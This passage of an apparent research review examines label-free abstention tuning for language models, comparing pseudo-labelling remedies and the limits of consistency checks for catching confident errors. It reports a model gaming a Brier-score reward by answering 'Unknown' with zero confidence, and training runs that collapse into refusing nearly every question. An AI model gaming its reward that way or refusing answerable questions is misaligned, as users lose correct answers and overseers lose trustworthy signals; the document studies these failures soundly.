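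One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more, and then partly recovered. By the end, the median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the mean was 0.65. The collapse may be less likely with free-form refusals, which these experiments didn't test, or with easier training questions.

A common way of scaling rewards, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, can also cancel the effect of the chosen penalty. If a group has seven refusals and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's scaled reward is −√7, or about −2.6, whatever λ is. A right answer among seven refusals gets +2.6. The model then breaks even at 50% accuracy, although a λ of 4.5 should require 82%. When the model refuses almost every time, such training can therefore encourage answers that the penalty was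 meant to prevent.

When a model is fine-tuned on frozen targets, the push back toward answering doesn't vanish. At g = 0.0001, an "answer" label still pushes with a strength of 1 − g, or 0.9999. The model can still refuse too often if it can't tell the two groups of questions apart, but the kept answers continue to counteract the refusals. Recomputing the labels can remove this protection, because lock-in replaces the kept answers with more refusals.

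In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the same result can arise in another way, also with correctness labels. They rewarded a model for stating its confidence accurately. Under one such reward, the Brier score, a right answer given with confidence c scores −(1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c². If the model has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence, it scores −0.24 on average. Replying "Unknown" with zero confidence counts as a wrong answer, so it scores 0, the highest possible score.

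Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to exploit this. With the Brier score or a logarithmic version as the only reward for content, it got at most 0.03% of answers right on any of four datasets, and some of its replies were "Unknown" with zero confidence. Adding one point for a right answer prevented the collapse on all four datasets under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic reward the model still got almost nothing right on one of the two mathematics datasets. When the researchers doubled the weight of the Brier penalty, an attempt had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. The model then abstained selectively on questions about a set of documents from which the researchers had removed some. Its accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness.

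Che and colleagues also recommend combining the two rewards. Their model answers every question during training and reports its confidence. It abstains only after training, when its confidence falls below a cut-off. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80% in the small model. The model can't escape the penalty by refusing to answer during training, but the method still requires an answer key.

Collapse can happen without labels, though. When An and Xu removed the correctness term from their reward for self-agreement, their model also abstained on almost everything.

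### How scattered mistakes might cancel

Sharing parameters across questions can also help. If the signal mislabels questions at random, the trained model may learn the general pattern and not the exceptions. Suppose 100 training questions ask for the birthdays of obscure people, and the model represents them too similarly to tell them apart. The signal labels 90 of them "decline" and ten "answer", because the samples for those ten happened to agree. The loss is lowest when the model declines each question with a probability of 0.9. At a low temperature it would then decline all 100, including the ten mislabelled ones. This works only if training stops before the model memorises individual questions.

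Labels based on uncertainty may suit this kind of averaging better than labels based on an answer key. Zhu and colleagues found that an answer key often gives opposite labels to questions that the model represents almost identically. They argue that a model's certainty varies smoothly between similar questions, while its correctness doesn't. When they selected training questions by certainty as well as correctness, far fewer similar questions had opposite labels. This might partly explain why Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between labelled and label-free tuning, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test certainty alone.

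An and colleagues tested smoothing more directly, again with an answer key. They trained a linear probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model would answer correctly. The probe gives similar questions similar predictions, so replacing the raw labels with its predictions smooths them. They then tuned models to abstain using each kind of label and compared the results on a score that combines how well a model answers and how well it declines. Across two models, four datasets and two versions of the probe, smoothed labels did better than raw ones in seven of 16 comparisons, worse in eight and the same in one.

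That is roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning already smooths the labels, but it would also happen if smoothing made no difference. Filtering was more effective. When An and colleagues kept only the quarter of questions on which the probe was most certain, the score was higher than with tuning on raw labels in all 16 comparisons. Ambiguous labels therefore seem to do some harm that ordinary training doesn't average away.

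A model can also learn to generalise abstention from very little data. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem about the cost of a phone call, with the initial price missing. They instructed a frozen copy of each model to abstain when a question is unanswerable. They then trained the model, which did not receive that instruction, to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the frozen copy.

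After ten updates, the 4-billion-parameter model handled 86.1% of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 47.0%. The unanswerable questions included some on history and graduate-level science. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on the same phone problem with the missing price restored had no such effect. The method used no answers, but Li and Gu chose the problem because they knew it was unanswerable, and that knowledge is a small piece of outside information.

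The smallest model peaked at 80.4% overall after four updates and fell to 73.1% after ten. Li and Gu attribute the drop to growing caution, but by the end the model wrongly declined only 0.3% of answerable questions, the same as before training. Entropy over the models' output tokens also fell sharply during training, so an entropy signal recomputed afterwards would probably indicate greater confidence.

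These results make it plausible that a model can learn a general habit of abstaining even when its training labels are imperfect. However, they concern missing premises, which Qwen3 often identified in its reasoning but did not act on. Training could build on doubt that was already in the model's reasoning, whereas a confident factual error may come with no such doubt.

### Why confident errors may not cancel

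Some errors look confident only because of chance in sampling. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8, ten samples will all agree on it 11% of the time, but samples for similar questions will usually include some disagreement, so smoothing across those questions should help. If the probability is 0.99, ten samples will all agree 90% of the time, and the same misconception or association may affect the closest questions too, so smoothing may help less.

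Suppose a model wrongly names the largest city as the capital of 20 countries. It is confident in 16 cases and unsure in four, so the signal labels 16 questions "answer" and four "decline". If the model treats all 20 alike, smoothing favours answering every one, including the four correctly labelled "decline", and so adds to the confident errors. The same obstacle arises in the theory of image classifiers, where correction requires enough correctly labelled neighbours.

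Smoothing also works on only one of the two pseudo-labels, the decision to answer or decline. Thousands of questions share that decision, so the pattern in the rest can correct a mistake in one. The answer text is specific to each question, so correct labels for the capitals of Turkey and Canada don't reveal that Australia's is Canberra.

Entropy may be a weak signal of error when wrong answers come from common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of such misconceptions. The average was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both well below the strictest cut-off that Tjandra and colleagues tried. Entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on correctness labels. On such questions, most wrong answers labelled "answer" would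 have nearly the same entropy as right answers with that label.

Wilson and colleagues' label-flipping experiments in mathematics, described earlier, suggest the same difference between random and systematic mistakes. Cheang and colleagues had poor results with refusal training on associated errors, which suggests that even correct labels may not generalise well to errors of this kind.

An experiment could test the argument by training three copies of a model to abstain. The first copy would get correct decision labels. The second would get the same labels, but with "decline" changed to "answer" for a random tenth of the questions the model gets wrong. The third would have the same number of labels changed, but only on the model's most confident errors. If smoothing works as described, the second copy should abstain almost as well as the first on new questions, while the third should answer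 more of the questions on which it is confidently wrong.

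## Which remedies carry over without any labels?

Semi-supervised learning has many ways to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes, but nearly all of them assume that the model also trains on some true labels, which steer it toward right answers. In label-free abstention tuning, every target comes from the model itself, so a remedy carries over only if it still helps without true labels. Its effect also depends on whether it changes the decision label or the answer text. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on abstention tuning, so much of the case for or against them must come from the update rules and related experiments.

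### Stricter and moving thresholds

The simplest remedy is to train only on very confident predictions. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) use the network's prediction on a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled picture as a pseudo-label, then train the network to predict that label from a heavily distorted copy. The network trains only on pseudo-labels to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.95. With 250 true labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for plain pseudo-labelling. A much lower threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points in one test, while 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

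In abstention tuning, a stricter cut-off changes the label on half-confident errors from "answer" to "abstain". These are the errors that training would have strengthened the most. A stricter cut-off can't remove errors that look as confident as right answers. It also has a bigger downside here than in image classification. FixMatch ignores a picture that falls below the threshold, whereas abstention tuning teaches the model to decline the question, so users lose every right answer below the cut-off.

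Two confidence cut-offs could reduce that drawback. The model would learn to answer the questions it is most confident about and decline those it is least confident about, and it would not train on the rest. An and colleagues' successful filter worked this way, but its probe needed an answer key. A label-free version would use entropy or log-probability instead of the probe.

A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass as a model grows more confident. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, show this with a two-class example in which confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Here d is the distance of an example from the decision boundary, and β grows during training. The example passes a threshold τ when

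d > ln(τ/(1 − τ)) / β

At τ = 0.95 the logarithm is 2.94, so doubling β from 1 to 2 cuts the required distance from 2.94 to 1.47. Doubtful examples closer to the boundary then get pseudo-labels, although the boundary hasn't moved. Keeping the same examples would require raising τ to 0.997. FreeMatch makes its threshold follow a running average of the model's own confidence, which needs no labels. On CIFAR-10 with one true label per class, its error rate was 5.78 points lower than that of *FlexMatch* (2021), which gives each class its own threshold.

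The same idea would slow the drift that repeated abstention tuning could cause. In the earlier example, a question's entropy fell from 1.50 to 0.60 after four rounds, which put it below the fixed cut-off of 0.75. If the researcher instead multiplied the cut-off in each round by 0.795, the share of average entropy that remains, the cut-off would be 0.30 after four rounds and the question would still be labelled "decline". Resetting the model's temperature in each round, as Sumit and colleagues do, should have a similar effect. Both measures limit the drift across rounds, but neither corrects the errors that were in the "answer" pile from the start.

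### A second test, and labels for what an answer is not

In a badly calibrated network, many confident predictions are wrong. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a test of stability. The method runs the network ten times on each picture with dropout on, so different random units are off each time. A pseudo-label counts only if its probability is at least 0.7, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 across the runs. The table gives the paper's test errors on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 true labels.

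| Training data | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| True labels only | 27.7 |
| All pseudo-labels added | 22.6 |
| Only confident pseudo-labels | 16.5 |
| Only confident pseudo-labels, after better calibration | 13.7 |
| Only confident and stable pseudo-labels | 9.5 |
| The same, plus negative labels | 8.1 |

In the first round, the confident and stable pseudo-labels were 94.9% accurate, compared with 77.4% for those chosen by confidence alone.

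The label-free abstention recipes have no equivalent of this test. Resampling an answer measures only how the model spreads its probability, because the network stays the same, whereas dropout changes the network itself. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.99 but loses it when a few units are turned off, dropout would reveal an error that ten samples would miss. It is unknown whether many confident errors are this fragile. A misconception that occurs often in the training text would probably survive dropout, so the test may work best on errors about less familiar subjects, which ordinary uncertainty signals already handle fairly well.

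The last row of the table adds negative labels, which mark a picture as not belonging to a class. Rizve and colleagues apply them to pictures with no accepted pseudo-label, for every class that reliably has a probability of at most 0.05. The loss for such a class is −ln(1 − p), so training lowers its probability further. *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses only negative labels to adapt a classifier to a new kind of picture, and draws them at random from the classes other than the pseudo-label. Random negative labels are rarely false. With ten classes and 30% of pseudo-labels wrong, only 0.30/9, or 3.3%, of the negative labels rule out the true class.

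This safety doesn't help much with free text. "The capital of Australia is not Reykjavik" is true, but the model learns almost nothing from it, and there are thousands of similar statements. Negative labels chosen by low probability would be more informative but also more dangerous. If a model gives "Sydney" 0.97 and "Canberra" 0.02, the 0.05 rule marks "Canberra" as wrong, and training reinforces the error. The "decline" label already provides the main benefit of negative labels, which is that the model can be trained on an uncertain question without endorsing any answer.

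### Softer targets

Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between hard and softened pseudo-labels as long as they kept the confidence threshold. Soft labels could matter more in abstention tuning, where there are no true labels to counteract the push toward a wrong answer.

For text, the easiest soft target is an ordinary random sample. A researcher would sample the training answers at temperature 1.0, without truncation, and train on them for one pass. This combination kept entropy flat the one time Sumit and colleagues tested it. In speech recognition, *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) found that training was more stable when the pseudo-labels were sampled transcriptions instead of the single best one.

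Sampled answers should therefore limit deepening with almost no downside, but they don't reduce preservation. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.97, about 97 of 100 sampled targets are "Sydney", and the model stays as wrong as before. The decision label can also be soft, so that the model learns, for example, to decline a question 30% of the time. An and colleagues tried a form of this with smoothed labels, which worked no better than the raw ones.

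### Restarts, split data and slow teachers

In repeated self-training, false labels affect the weights, which then affect the next labels. Rizve and colleagues interrupt this loop by training a new network from scratch after each round. The number of false labels still rose from about 1,000 at the first selection to 4,400 at the tenth round, because the number of accepted pseudo-labels grew from about 20,200 to 45,600 while their accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.3%. The paper's main ablation does not test the restarts separately.

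*Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022) combines restarts with a fixed split of the unlabelled pictures. The network trains on one half and labels the other, so it never labels a picture it has just trained on. The halves swap roles in the next round.

Restarting a language model means returning to its original weights, which with LoRA only requires discarding the added ones. If the researcher also measures uncertainty on the original model, every round has the same labels, so repeating the process is pointless. If the researcher measures it on the tuned model instead, restarting resets the weights, but the false labels still carry over into the next round.

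Splitting the questions looks more useful. In Sumit and colleagues' standard loop, entropy fell quickly on the training questions, while confidence on new questions rose only slightly. Questions in the unused half should therefore keep more of their original uncertainty, and fewer should cross the cut-off. Splitting can't expose errors that the model made confidently before tuning, because the same model labels both halves.

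A gentler alternative is to let the labels change slowly. In Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, a second copy of the network, the teacher, supplies the targets. Its weights θ′ follow the weights θ of the network in training:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

With α = 0.999 for most of training and 250 true labels, the error rate on photographs of house numbers was 4.35%, compared with 9.69% when the network supplied its own targets. In abstention tuning, the teacher would start as a copy of the original model and supply the uncertainty signal. After n updates, the original weights would make up α^n of the teacher. At α = 0.999, that is 61% after 500 updates, 37% after 1,000 and under 1% after 5,000. A slowly changing teacher therefore delays the feedback loop but doesn't prevent it. At α = 1 the teacher never changes, so the signal is frozen.

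Neither a slow nor a frozen teacher corrects the mistakes it starts with. *DualFete* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied teacher-student training for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans. It found that with methods such as Tarvainen and Valpola's, the teacher and student ended up sharing many errors, and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels hardly changed. Its own remedy checks whether learning from a pseudo-label also reduces the loss on labelled scans, so it needs labels. Freezing does not stop errors from deepening either, as He and colleagues showed with 1,024 updates on frozen votes.

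### Fixing coverage

A classifier can also assign too many examples to a few classes. Distribution alignment counters this by pushing the frequencies of the predicted classes toward those in the labelled set. When Sohn and colleagues added it to FixMatch, the error rate on CIFAR-100 with 400 true labels fell from about 49% to 40.1%.

The decision label has two classes, so the counterpart is to fix the share of questions the model learns to answer. This stops the model from drifting toward answering everything. It also stops a drift toward refusing everything, if the researcher forbids refusals when re-ranking the questions. Because the share is fixed, a new confident error can enter the set of questions to answer only if another question leaves. Errors can still come to make up more of that set, much as Ding's marginal-entropy bonus kept answers balanced while accuracy fell to chance.

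Choosing the right share of questions to answer is harder. Image researchers can estimate class frequencies from their labelled pictures, but without labels nobody knows how many questions a model can answer correctly. Fixing the share for each topic, by analogy with class-specific thresholds, would often make matters worse. Suppose a model gets 90% of capitals right and 5% of birthdays. If it must answer 60 of every 100 questions on each topic, it gets at least 55 birthdays wrong and declines at least 30 capitals it would have got right.

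### Rephrased questions

FixMatch depends heavily on training with distorted pictures. When Sohn and colleagues trained the network on lightly altered copies instead, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. For questions, the obvious counterpart to distorting a picture is rewording, which could be used in two places.

The researcher can filter questions by asking the model each one in several wordings and labeling it "decline" if the answers disagree. This can catch errors that depend on the wording, but most confident errors don't seem to depend on it. If each question in Ding's data had a similar number of participants, roughly three quarters of GPT-4.1's confident errors recurred under every participant's prompt and would have passed the filter. The multiple-choice format may inflate that figure. Like any stricter test, the filter would also reject some right answers.

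The other use, which is closer to FixMatch, takes the answer to one wording as the target for all the others. This helps when the chosen answer is right, but spreads the error when it is wrong. A model that says "Sydney" to the original question but "Canberra" to an unusual rewording would learn to say "Sydney" to both. Training on rewordings is safer for questions labelled "decline", because a mistake there can make the model withhold a correct answer but never teaches it a false one.

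### Leaving the answer out of the loss

A researcher who only wants to teach a model when to answer doesn't need to train it to imitate its own answers. The loss for a question labelled "answer" is −ln g − ln p. Dropping the second term removes the direct push toward the wrong answer but still trains the decision whether to answer.

Two mistakes would be easy to make here. Removing the answered questions from the training set would leave only refusals, and the model would probably learn to refuse everything. Masking every token of the answer would also remove the training signal for the decision to answer, because in an ordinary reply the first token of "Sydney" both starts the answer and rules out "I don't know".

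The format therefore has to separate the decision from the answer. The model could start with a marker for "answer" or "decline", with the loss covering only that marker and the text of refusals. Or it could answer first and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure", as in R-Tuning-U, with the loss covering only the added phrase. The second format lets the model judge a finished answer. Kumaran and colleagues' results favour this order, because the hidden state just after the answer predicted the model's verdict far better than token probabilities did.

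No published study appears to compare abstention tuning with and without the loss on answer tokens. Masking that loss shouldn't correct any existing errors, and changes to shared weights could still affect the answers. The closest evidence comes from work on training a model's stated confidence.

### Training stated confidence on the model's own judgement

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, train only the confidence that a model states alongside its answer. Their method, SECL, takes its targets from P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer. Models tend to endorse any answer put to them, so SECL compares P(True) for the model's answer a with P(True) for several alternatives:

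signal = P(True | a)^(1/τ) / Σ_x P(True | x)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over the answer and the alternatives, and τ is a temperature. This formula is from the paper's appendix, but the one in its main text could not produce the high confidences the paper reports.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" with a P(True) of 0.9, and gives 0.8 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "Melbourne" and 0.1 each to "Perth" and "Brisbane". With τ = 0.7, the signal is 0.47, well below 0.9, because "Canberra" also has a high P(True). If "Canberra" had only 0.1, the signal would be 0.75. The comparison therefore exposes an error only when the list includes another answer, right or wrong, with a high P(True).

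The signal comes from the original model, without the LoRA weights, so training can't corrupt it. Each target moves the stated confidence c only a little toward the signal c*:

target = c + 0.5 × clip(c* − c, −0.15, 0.15)

A model that states 95% when the signal is 47% gets a target of 87.5%. The loss is the squared difference between the stated confidence and this target, and has no term for the answer. SECL skips questions where the two roughly agree, and trains only in bursts when the model's entropy suggests a new kind of question. It trained on 6% to 26% of a stream of 2,000 questions, which covered school mathematics, exam questions, school science and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

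Overall accuracy stayed within one point of the original for all four models, though it changed by up to three points on individual subjects. This result is the best available evidence that a model can learn to report uncertainty when the loss excludes its answers.

### Better calibrated, but worse at ranking

The table compares the confidence each model stated before training, the signal, and the confidence it stated after training.

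| Model | Calibration error: before | signal | after | AUROC: before | signal | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

Every trained model had lower calibration error than the signal it had learned from, but all were worse than the signal at ranking, and three were worse at it than before training. SECL's success on calibration is therefore of limited use for abstention, which depends on ranking.

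The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. A model that stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question would score 0.244, 0.229, 0.250 and 0.222 for the four models in the table's order. After SECL, the scores were 0.241, 0.222, 0.254 and 0.251. Two models did slightly better than this baseline and two did worse. Much of the calibration gain probably comes from lowering confidence across whole subjects.

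TruthfulQA is the closest test of whether SECL works on confident errors. For three of the models, the signal separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82. After training, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.45, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Llama 3.2-3B's calibration error on these questions fell from 0.372 to 0.068, but withholding its least confident answers would have removed a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

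For abstention it would be better to use the signal directly, which takes about six passes through the model per question. Its results on TruthfulQA also somewhat overstate its performance, because the multiple-choice options served as the alternatives and so always included the right answer. A model that has to generate its own alternatives may leave the right answer out.

The choice of signal matters even more than the training method. When Hedna and colleagues replaced P(True) with agreement among ten samples, Llama 3.2-3B's calibration error rose from 0.170 before training to 0.432. They attribute this to the overconfidence of sample agreement, but overconfidence alone could produce an error of at most 0.386, because the highest confidence the model can state is 95% and its accuracy was 56.4%. Some answers must also have ended up with too little confidence. Methods based on semantic entropy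 may have the same problem, since it also measures agreement among samples.

SECL trains without an answer key, but its temperature settings were probably chosen using one. Each model has its own temperature τ, and the selected values are those with the lowest calibration error in the paper, which can't be measured without correct answers. For Llama 3.2-3B, changing τ from 0.7 to 1.5 gives the signal a calibration error of 0.169, no better than the untrained model's confidence. For Qwen 2.5-3B, the signal was worse than the stated confidence at every temperature tried, which someone without labels could not have known in advance.

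### Confidence training needs examples of doubt

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to write an answer followed by a percentage. Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model for each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the confidence target by the number correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned experiment kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training on false answers. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, and the model learned to state high confidence everywhere. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

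Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not part of the registered plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control that shuffled the same confidence targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the model had learned more than the answer format. The trained model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every test question. If it declined the questions marked 5%, it would answer about half and get 23% of those wrong.

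The paper's method needs labels, because it sets its targets by counting correct samples, which requires an answer key. The paper nonetheless describes the targets as coming from the model's own sampling distribution and not from an outside judge of correctness. The count also exposes blind spots, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Ten matching wrong answers get a target of 5%, whereas a target based on agreement alone would be 95%. The count itself ranked answers on the test questions with an AUROC of 0.999.

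The lesson about filtering should still apply without labels. A researcher who copies FixMatch and discards every low-confidence question removes all the examples from which a model could learn to abstain. The filter has to keep some questions on which the model is clearly uncertain, even when its answers are mostly wrong.

In Cacioli's experiment, training answers and confidence together also lowered trivia accuracy by about 7.5 points, with or without the filter. Cacioli suggests having the model reproduce its original greedy answer word for word and then add a confidence, but has not tested this. If the loss included the answer, the model would be trained on its own confident errors, as in label-free tuning. Masking the answer in the loss would avoid this.

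### What each remedy could limit

Most of the entries below are inferences from how the training works, not measurements on abstaining models.

| Remedy | Target it changes | Preserved errors | Deepening | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter cut-off | decision | removes only the less confident ones | limits it | probably limits it |
| Cut-off that follows the model's confidence | decision | no effect | no effect on answers already kept | limits it across rounds |
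| Stability under dropout | decision | may remove fragile ones | limits it for errors it removes | unclear |
| Negative labels | answer text | no effect | may worsen it | unclear |
| Answers sampled at temperature 1.0 | answer text | no effect | limits it | probably limits it |
| Restarts with split questions | both | no effect | limits build-up across rounds | limits it across rounds |
| Slow-moving teacher | both | no effect | slows it | slows it |
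| Frozen signal | both | no effect | still possible | prevents spread through new labels |
| Fixed coverage | decision | no effect | no effect | caps the number of answers, not the errors among them |
| Rewordings as a filter | decision | removes those that depend on wording | limits it for errors it removes | probably limits it |
| Rewordings as training inputs | answer text | no effect | may worsen it | may worsen it |
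| No loss on answer tokens | answer text | no effect | removes the direct push | probably limits it |
| Training stated confidence | decision | flags only those that the signal detects | removes the direct push if the loss excludes answers | unclear |

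## What outside information is needed to find the remaining confident errors?

Most of the label-free remedies can limit how far training deepens or spreads confident errors, but few of them find the errors. To see why, imagine two worlds with the same model and the same list of questions. Australia's capital is Canberra in the first world and Sydney in the second. In both, the model answers "Sydney" with complete confidence. A label-free procedure has only the model and the questions, so it makes the same decision in both worlds. Letting the model answer keeps an error in the first world, while making it decline loses a correct answer in the second. More samples, rewordings and hidden states can't distinguish the two worlds, because they are also the same in both.

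Label-free training can still work. If Sydney were Australia's capital, most writers would say so, and a model trained on their text would differ from one trained on ours. But this relies on the assumption that training text makes a model more confident in true answers than in false ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion about methods that improve a model without feedback by making its answers to different questions easier to predict from one another. In their account, the supervision comes from the pretrained model itself, and their accuracy guarantee depends on how closely that model approximates the source of the right answers, which it does poorly for common misconceptions.

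*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) similarly proves that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data changed, because the same observations fit different error rates. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also shows that a detector trained only on true statements generally can't learn to recognise false ones, though this becomes possible with examples labelled false.

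### Can logical consistency replace an answer key?

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) seems to contradict this. Its method estimated the accuracy of several classifiers to within a few percent using only unlabelled data. The method treats agreement between classifiers as evidence that they are right, and it uses logical rules to detect errors, because predictions that break a rule can't all be correct. If a model names both Sydney and Canberra as Australia's only capital, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the true capital is.

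Such a contradiction is evidence of an error, but it doesn't show which answer is false, and a model that is consistently wrong never contradicts itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out exactly how much can be learned from contradictions. They had 15 open-weight models judge pairs of opposite claims, of which exactly one is true. In one pair, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72 and the second is that it is larger. A model that accepts both contradicts itself, but a model that accepts only the false one makes what they call a flip, which looks just like a correct verdict.

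They then compare two models. Let FA be the share of pairs on which both models accept the false claim, CF the share on which both accept both claims, and U the share on which both accept at least one claim in common. Then

CF ≤ FA ≤ U

and unlabelled verdicts can't narrow this range. The proof applies the two-worlds argument to each pair. If both models accept only "larger", they are both wrong in one world and both right in the other, and the observations are identical. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, share a false claim on ten, and contradict themselves on six of those. The contradictions certify an error rate of at least 6%. If the models accept a common claim on 95 pairs, the data are also compatible with 95%. In the experiments, the median upper limit for the models' yes-or-no answers was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while the true rate was between 2% and 33%.

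Platanios and colleagues get a much tighter estimate because their first clue, that agreement suggests correctness, is an assumption about the world. It can be a good assumption, but it fails when models share mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested a classic estimator of this kind, which assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true answer. On film reviews, it usually underestimated the measured rate of shared error. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) makes the same distinction: without an answer key, logic can be used to check whether an evaluation is consistent, but not whether it is true.

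Training for consistency also removes the contradictions that help expose errors. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' answers. If a model learned to treat opposite claims consistently, nearly all of its errors would be flips, in which it gets both claims wrong.

Answers can also be consistent with one another because they track something other than truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing when the hidden criterion for a good poem was that it mentioned the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on political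 statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most of the methods classified the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

Consistency checks also miss many errors on ordinary questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models from two frontier families on several variants of financial questions. For 60% of the wrong answers, the model was at least 80% consistent, and in 77.7% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Even a test that required complete agreement would therefore miss nearly half of all the errors (0.60 × 0.777 = 47%).

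### Reading the answer with a second model

Tan and colleagues try to detect self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample, with the help of a second model. This verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its hidden states predicts whether the answer is right. Another probe reads the first model's own hidden states, and the final score is a weighted average:

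score = (1 − λ) × score from the answering model + λ × score from the verifier

The table gives the AUROC for self-consistent errors over four answering models and two datasets.

| Where the probes were trained | Answering model only | With verifier | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.06 |
| Other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.08 |

Adding the verifier helped in all sixteen comparisons. Part of the benefit comes from using a stronger model. When Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions, a probe on its own states reached 0.825, compared with 0.813 for probes on verifiers with 3 billion parameters, and 0.874 and 0.869 for probes on verifiers with 70 and 72 billion. With the largest verifier, the best λ was 1, so the answering model's states contributed nothing.

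The method uses answers already marked right or wrong to train the probes, and Tan and colleagues choose λ by its performance on labelled validation data. The second row of the table is more encouraging for abstention training because its probes were trained without labels from the dataset they were tested on. A researcher could train such probes on an existing trivia dataset and apply them to a subject for which nobody has collected answers.

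### How often do two models share an error?

Tan and colleagues turned to a second model because self-consistent errors seemed to overlap little between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports far more overlap. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

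These percentages have different denominators. Suppose model A makes 100 self-consistent errors, and model B answers 70 of those questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. If B gives A's wrong answer on 18 of the 30, Kim and colleagues would measure 60% agreement. If B repeats that answer in every sample for ten of the 18, Tan and colleagues would measure 10% overlap, because they divide by all 100. The 9.6% also comes from a single pair whose second model has five times as many parameters as the first, and a larger model should get more of the questions right.

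For abstention, the useful measure is the share of one model's confident errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. Tan and colleagues' result implies that this share is at most about 90% for their pair, since B may still give A's answer without repeating it in every sample. In Gorbett and colleagues' true-or-false tasks, with probes as the judges, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate judge's errors. The true-or-false format leaves less room for disagreement, because two judges who are both wrong about a claim must have given the same answer.

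Choosing a model from another company may help less than one would expect. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of shared errors is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving one model's error rate reduces them to 6.3%. The two values of ρ are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families for one type of probe. The measured rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

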